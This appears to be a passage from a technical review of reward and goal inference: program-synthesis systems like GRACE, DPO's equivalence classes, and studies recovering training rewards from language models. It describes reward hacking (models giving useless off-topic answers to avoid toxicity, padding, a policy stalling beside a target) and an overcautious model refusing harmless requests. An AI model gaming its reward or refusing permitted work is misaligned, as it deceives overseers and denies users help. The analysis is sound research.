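An observer can test rival goals in new environments only if the search has kept them. Systems that infer or generate goals as code differ a lot in which goals they keep, and some do not look for duplicates.

### Reward programs written by a language model

*GRACE* infers rewards from examples of success and failure. Many of its tests use BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". For each task, a language model sees eight runs by an expert and eight by an agent that moves at random, and writes a first set of reward programs in Python. The search then repeats these steps up to 100 times:

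1. Pick programs at random, favouring those with high fitness.
2. Show each one to the language model, with examples of states that it scores badly, and ask for a better version.
3. Keep the 20 fittest programs, old or new.

The search returns the program with the highest fitness. *GRACE* describes no step that removes duplicates by text, output or behaviour. Programs with the same outputs have the same fitness, so copies of one good program could fill many of the 20 places and supply most of the parents for the next round. Removing them would make room for other candidates, but it would save less work than in a bottom-up search. Most of the work is in asking the language model for programs, and the search can recognise a duplicate only after the model has written it. Each simulated robot task took about 2,000 such requests.

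The fitness formula gives different scores to some rewards that lead to the same behaviour. If r is the reward in a state and p is the probability of the agent's action there, fitness is the average of ln(eʳ/(eʳ + p)) over expert states plus the average of ln(p/(eʳ + p)) over the other states. With p = 0.5, rewards of 2 for expert states and −2 for the rest have a fitness of about −0.3. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change behaviour in a task of fixed length, but it lowers the fitness to about −0.6. The search therefore favours one reward over others that are equivalent to it, without identifying which rewards are equivalent.

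It also favours rewards that are easy to learn from. If an agent trained on a reward gets stuck, the language model has to rewrite the reward so that it rises steadily along the expert's path. Such additions need not be potential shaping, so they can change which policy is best. One published program gives 100 when the agent faces the target and 1/(1 + d) otherwise, where d is the distance in cells. An agent that stands next to the target but looks away gets 0.5 per step. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, turning to face the target immediately returns 100, while waiting one step first returns 0.5 + 0.999 × 100 = 100.4. The best policy is therefore to wait beside the target until the last possible moment. *GRACE* measures how often agents succeed, so an agent that waited would score as well as one that didn't.

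In all 20 BabyAI tasks, the winning programs correctly separated expert states from failures, including in runs the search had not seen. But on the task of opening the door that matches a key, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. The inferred reward may have been wrong, or it may have been right but hard to learn from.

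Some of the inferred rewards were wrong. In a task where the agent has to open two doors in a given order, the search often proposed a reward that ignored the order, because it counted only the final expert states as successes, and a state with both doors open doesn't show which opened first. In another task, the agent has to move two balls to opposite rooms, and some rewards only required it to pick up both balls and drop them anywhere. Adding a suitable failed run corrects such mistakes. For the simulated robots, the system finds failures by itself. It trains an agent on the current best reward, adds the states that agent visits to the failures, and searches again. If the agent exploits a mistake in the reward, the added states will expose it.

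The tests changed the setting only modestly. The BabyAI agents faced new layouts of the same tasks. Three levels were newly invented, but the system got demonstrations for those too. The biggest change was in the phone tasks, where the system inferred rewards from recordings of people using a clock app and then trained agents in a separate phone simulator. None of the tests altered the dynamics or the discount factor after the system inferred a reward.

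### Keeping one game of each kind

The game generator by Davidson and colleagues starts from goals that people wrote down, not from behaviour. It learns a fitness score by contrasting the 98 human games with 100,352 corrupted versions of them, then searches for new games that score highly.

The search stores its results in an archive with 2,000 cells. Eleven features of a game's structure determine its cell, such as how many of its parts involve stacking blocks. If two games belong in the same cell, the archive keeps only the fitter one. This limits near-copies, but sharing a cell doesn't correspond to any of the usual notions of equivalence. Games that reward different things can compete for one cell, and functionally equivalent games can be in different cells if their texts differ enough. The 98 human games occupy only 47 cells, so an archive built from them would discard 51. Discarding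 them is reasonable for a system that needs a varied collection, but someone trying to work out which game a child is playing might well need one of them.

A separate check flags faults in a game's text, including redundant conditions and conditions that are always true. The search keeps games that fail this check in a second archive so it can still build on them, but it never returns them as results.

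Davidson and colleagues also compared outputs, but only after the search had finished. To check whether the generated games merely copied human ones, they scored recorded play sessions with generated and human games from the same cells, and the scores differed substantially. Human raters found these generated games about as human-like as the human ones, but gave lower ratings to games from cells with no human example. In another test, a fitness score learned from 78 of the games worked about as well as one learned from all 98. Nobody tested whether a winning game could predict a player's actions in a different room, since the system was not built to explain behaviour.

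### Inferring a goal from six shots

Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, do infer goals from behaviour. People played a game similar to Angry Birds, in which they launched a ball at bins, boxes and portals. They invented their own goals and recorded at least six shots for each. A shot has one of 100 powers and one of 360 angles, so a computer can score all 36,000 possible shots under any goal. The method has four steps:

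1. Score every possible shot under each candidate goal.
2. Normalise the scores and blur them slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit.
3. Convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax.
4. Choose the goal under which the recorded shots are most probable.

The candidates are between two and eight human goals for the same level, all with equal prior weight. Over 354 goals, the method chose correctly more often than chance in all ten versions of the levels and for every number of candidates. The average log probability of a held-out shot under its true goal was −9.61. For a shot chosen at random it would be −ln 36,000, or −10.49, so the true goal makes a typical shot about 2.4 times as probable as random choice does. Six shots together are about 200 times as probable, but another candidate may fit them nearly as well.

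The paper does not discuss duplicates. If the only way into a bin is through a portal, the goals "land in the bin" and "go through the portal and land in the bin" give the same score to all 36,000 shots, and the method can only guess between them. The reported accuracy counts a wrong guess as an ordinary mistake. It would be easy to find such pairs by comparing their tables of scores, and then to run both programs on a level where the bin is open. Davidson and colleagues had five levels, each in a full and a simplified version, but they tested each goal only on the level people had invented it for.

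### Comparing programs by their output

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) takes duplicates into account during the search. Its system writes programs that detect events in a physics simulation, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle, and uses these events to write reward programs. A new detector gets a higher fitness if it responds at different times from the detectors already in the library. The system also repeats the search several times, groups detectors that respond at similar times, and combines one detector from each group.

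This comes close to merging by observational equivalence, with some tolerance for small differences, and it has the same weakness when new data arrive.

| System | Data | How it treats duplicates | How it picks a winner | Tests in changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GRACE* | successful and failed runs | no step described | highest fitness | new layouts, and a phone simulator |
| Davidson and colleagues, bedroom games | 98 written games | keeps one for each combination of structural features | highest fitness in each cell | none |
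| Davidson and colleagues, ball game | at least six shots for each goal | not discussed | highest likelihood | none |
| Memery and Subr | recorded simulations | favours new outputs, groups similar ones | fitness, including novelty | new scenes with the same kind of physics |

None of these systems compares candidates by the policies they produce.

### The shift that preferences cannot reveal

Language models offer a cleaner case, because a common way of training them has an equivalence class that one can work out in a few lines. Let r(x,y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

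e^r(x,y₁) / (e^r(x,y₁) + e^r(x,y₂))

Developers fit a reward to these comparisons, then train the model to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have shifted from the reference model's.

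Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. Adding f(x) multiplies every exponential in the preference formula by e^f(x), which cancels. The same happens in the formula for the best policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/λ), so the policy stays the same.

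Solving for the reward shows that nothing else can vary:

r(x,y) = λ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x)

If the reference model gives every answer some probability, two rewards with the same best policy agree on the first term. The second term depends only on the prompt x, so the rewards differ only by a shift f(x). This shift is potential shaping in a single-step task, with Φ(x) = −f(x).

The canonical form drops the second term, leaving λ times the log of how much more probable the answer has become. Direct preference optimization adjusts the policy until these canonical rewards fit people's comparisons. It needs neither a separate reward model nor the value of Z(x), which would require summing over all possible answers.

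Suppose λ = 1 and each of two prompts has two possible answers.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Probability under best policy | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | clear | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| How to boil an egg | rambling | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| How to treat a burn | useless | −5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| How to treat a burn | dangerous | −8 | 0.8 | 0.17 | −1.57 |

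For the first prompt, Z = 0.2e² + 0.8e = 3.65 and ln Z = 1.30, so the clear answer's canonical reward is 2 − 1.30 = 0.70. If the original rewards were 102 and 101, ln Z would be 101.30 and the canonical rewards would be the same.

Within each prompt, the gap between the answers is still 1 or 3, but the useless advice about burns now scores higher than the clear answer about eggs. Canonical rewards could therefore badly mislead anyone who used them to find a model's worst answers. The scores also depend on the reference model. If it gave both egg answers a probability of 0.5, the clear one would score 0.38 instead of 0.70.

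Some earlier methods shifted the rewards to average zero for each prompt, which also loses the comparison between prompts. The original data never contained that comparison, since people only compared answers to the same prompt. Learning it would take another kind of data, such as ratings on a common scale.

The missing information doesn't matter for a model that answers one prompt at a time, because the model doesn't influence which prompt it gets. But in a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Suppose f(x) is 10 when the user is angry and 0 otherwise. This term would have no effect on training with single answers, but a model trained to maximise the total reward of a conversation would be rewarded for making users angry.

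### Two variations on the same class

Theorists also use the prompt-only shift to shorten their lists of candidate rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers a set of rewards in which no two have the same differences between answers. This set has one member for each class, so it contains no more rewards than there are policies. The true reward may not be in the set, but one of its members gives exactly the same preferences.

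*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at one step. Its equivalence class is much larger because the shift can depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens. The class again has a unique representative, λ times the log ratio for the next token. The shift is harmless if the model chooses each token by that token's reward alone, as the proof assumes. But suppose the shift adds 10 to every token right after "Sorry". A model that maximised the total reward for the whole answer could then increase that total by producing "Sorry", so the rewards with and without the shift would not be equivalent for that model.

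### Recovering a training reward from a model's answers

Anyone who can read the probabilities of both the trained model and its reference can calculate λ ln(π/π_ref) directly. If training reached the best policy, this is the canonical form of the training reward. But it only restates how training changed each answer's probability, and calculating it for a new prompt requires the models' probabilities for that prompt. Researchers who want a reward that explains the changes, or who can only see samples of the answers, fit a separate reward.

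In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from pairs of answers, each with a non-toxic answer from the trained model and a toxic one from the original model. The recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training new models on the recovered rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. For the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward.

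Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the training procedure. Eight of the 60 classified text about equally well but gave different scores. Some gave large positive scores to non-toxic sentences, and others gave large negative scores to toxic ones. They see this variety as a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference. But some of it may come from prompt-only shifts. A reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text is equivalent to one of 0 and −10, since they differ by a constant. Converting all eight to canonical form would show how many are not equivalent, but the researchers compared the raw scores. All eight also come from a single run on the same data, so their differences are not evidence of differences between people.

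Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model, and each weight starts with a normal prior centred on zero. They split the data into five rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. For a model with a billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after the sequential updates, although accuracy was similar.

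That reduction is spread over 2,048 weights, one for each number this model uses to represent text. If spread evenly, it makes the standard deviation of each weight only about 16% smaller, so many rival rewards could still fit.

Training new models on the recovered rewards gave a more telling result. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model avoided toxic words by giving useless answers that wandered off topic, repeated themselves and broke off suddenly. Rewards from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without these problems. The first-round reward had used only a fifth of the data and was less accurate, so ambiguity may not be the only cause of the hacking.

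Bou and colleagues could have predicted from theorems about equivalence classes that some rewards would fit the recorded answers and still fail when a model optimised them, but not that an ordinary fitting method would find such a reward, or what the failure would look like. A toy world with two routes couldn't have shown them this either, because it has no equivalent of a sentence that breaks off to avoid a rude word.

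### A recovered reward that gives nearly the same model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) state in *IR³* that many rewards can produce the same policy and that they do not need the exact one. They show a network one answer from the trained model and several from the original model, all to the same prompt, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels, as it does in direct preference optimization. The weight λ also stays unknown, so the network learns the reward divided by λ.

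They tested this on models trained with five known rewards. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards and asked GPT-4 to choose between each new model's answers and the original model's. The new models won 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean GPT-4 could not tell them apart. A model trained by direct preference optimization, with the original model's answers as the preferred ones, came slightly closer to 50%, at 49.6%. A model trained to imitate those answers won 38.5% of the time.

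A win rate near 50% is good evidence that the recovered reward works on prompts like those in the test. It cannot show that the two rewards are equivalent, because nobody can test every prompt. Proofs give a stronger result, that no number of comparisons within prompts can reveal f(x), however well the new model does. In a toy world, one can also check every state and then change the dynamics to see exactly when two rewards start to produce different behaviour.

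The ambiguity matters more when Beigi and colleagues break the recovered reward into readable features to find those that encourage reward hacking. For one model that gave needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including padding and unnecessary caveats. Penalising the features found in an overcautious model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. This drop supports their reading of those features, since changing the reward changed the behaviour as expected. But a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as "the user asks about medicine", could have any weight without affecting the fit, so an auditor could not learn from its weight what the model's training rewarded.

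In all three projects, the researchers knew which reward had trained the model, so they could compare the recovered reward with it. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has neither the true reward nor the reference model, and without the reference model as a baseline, the auditor cannot calculate even the canonical form.
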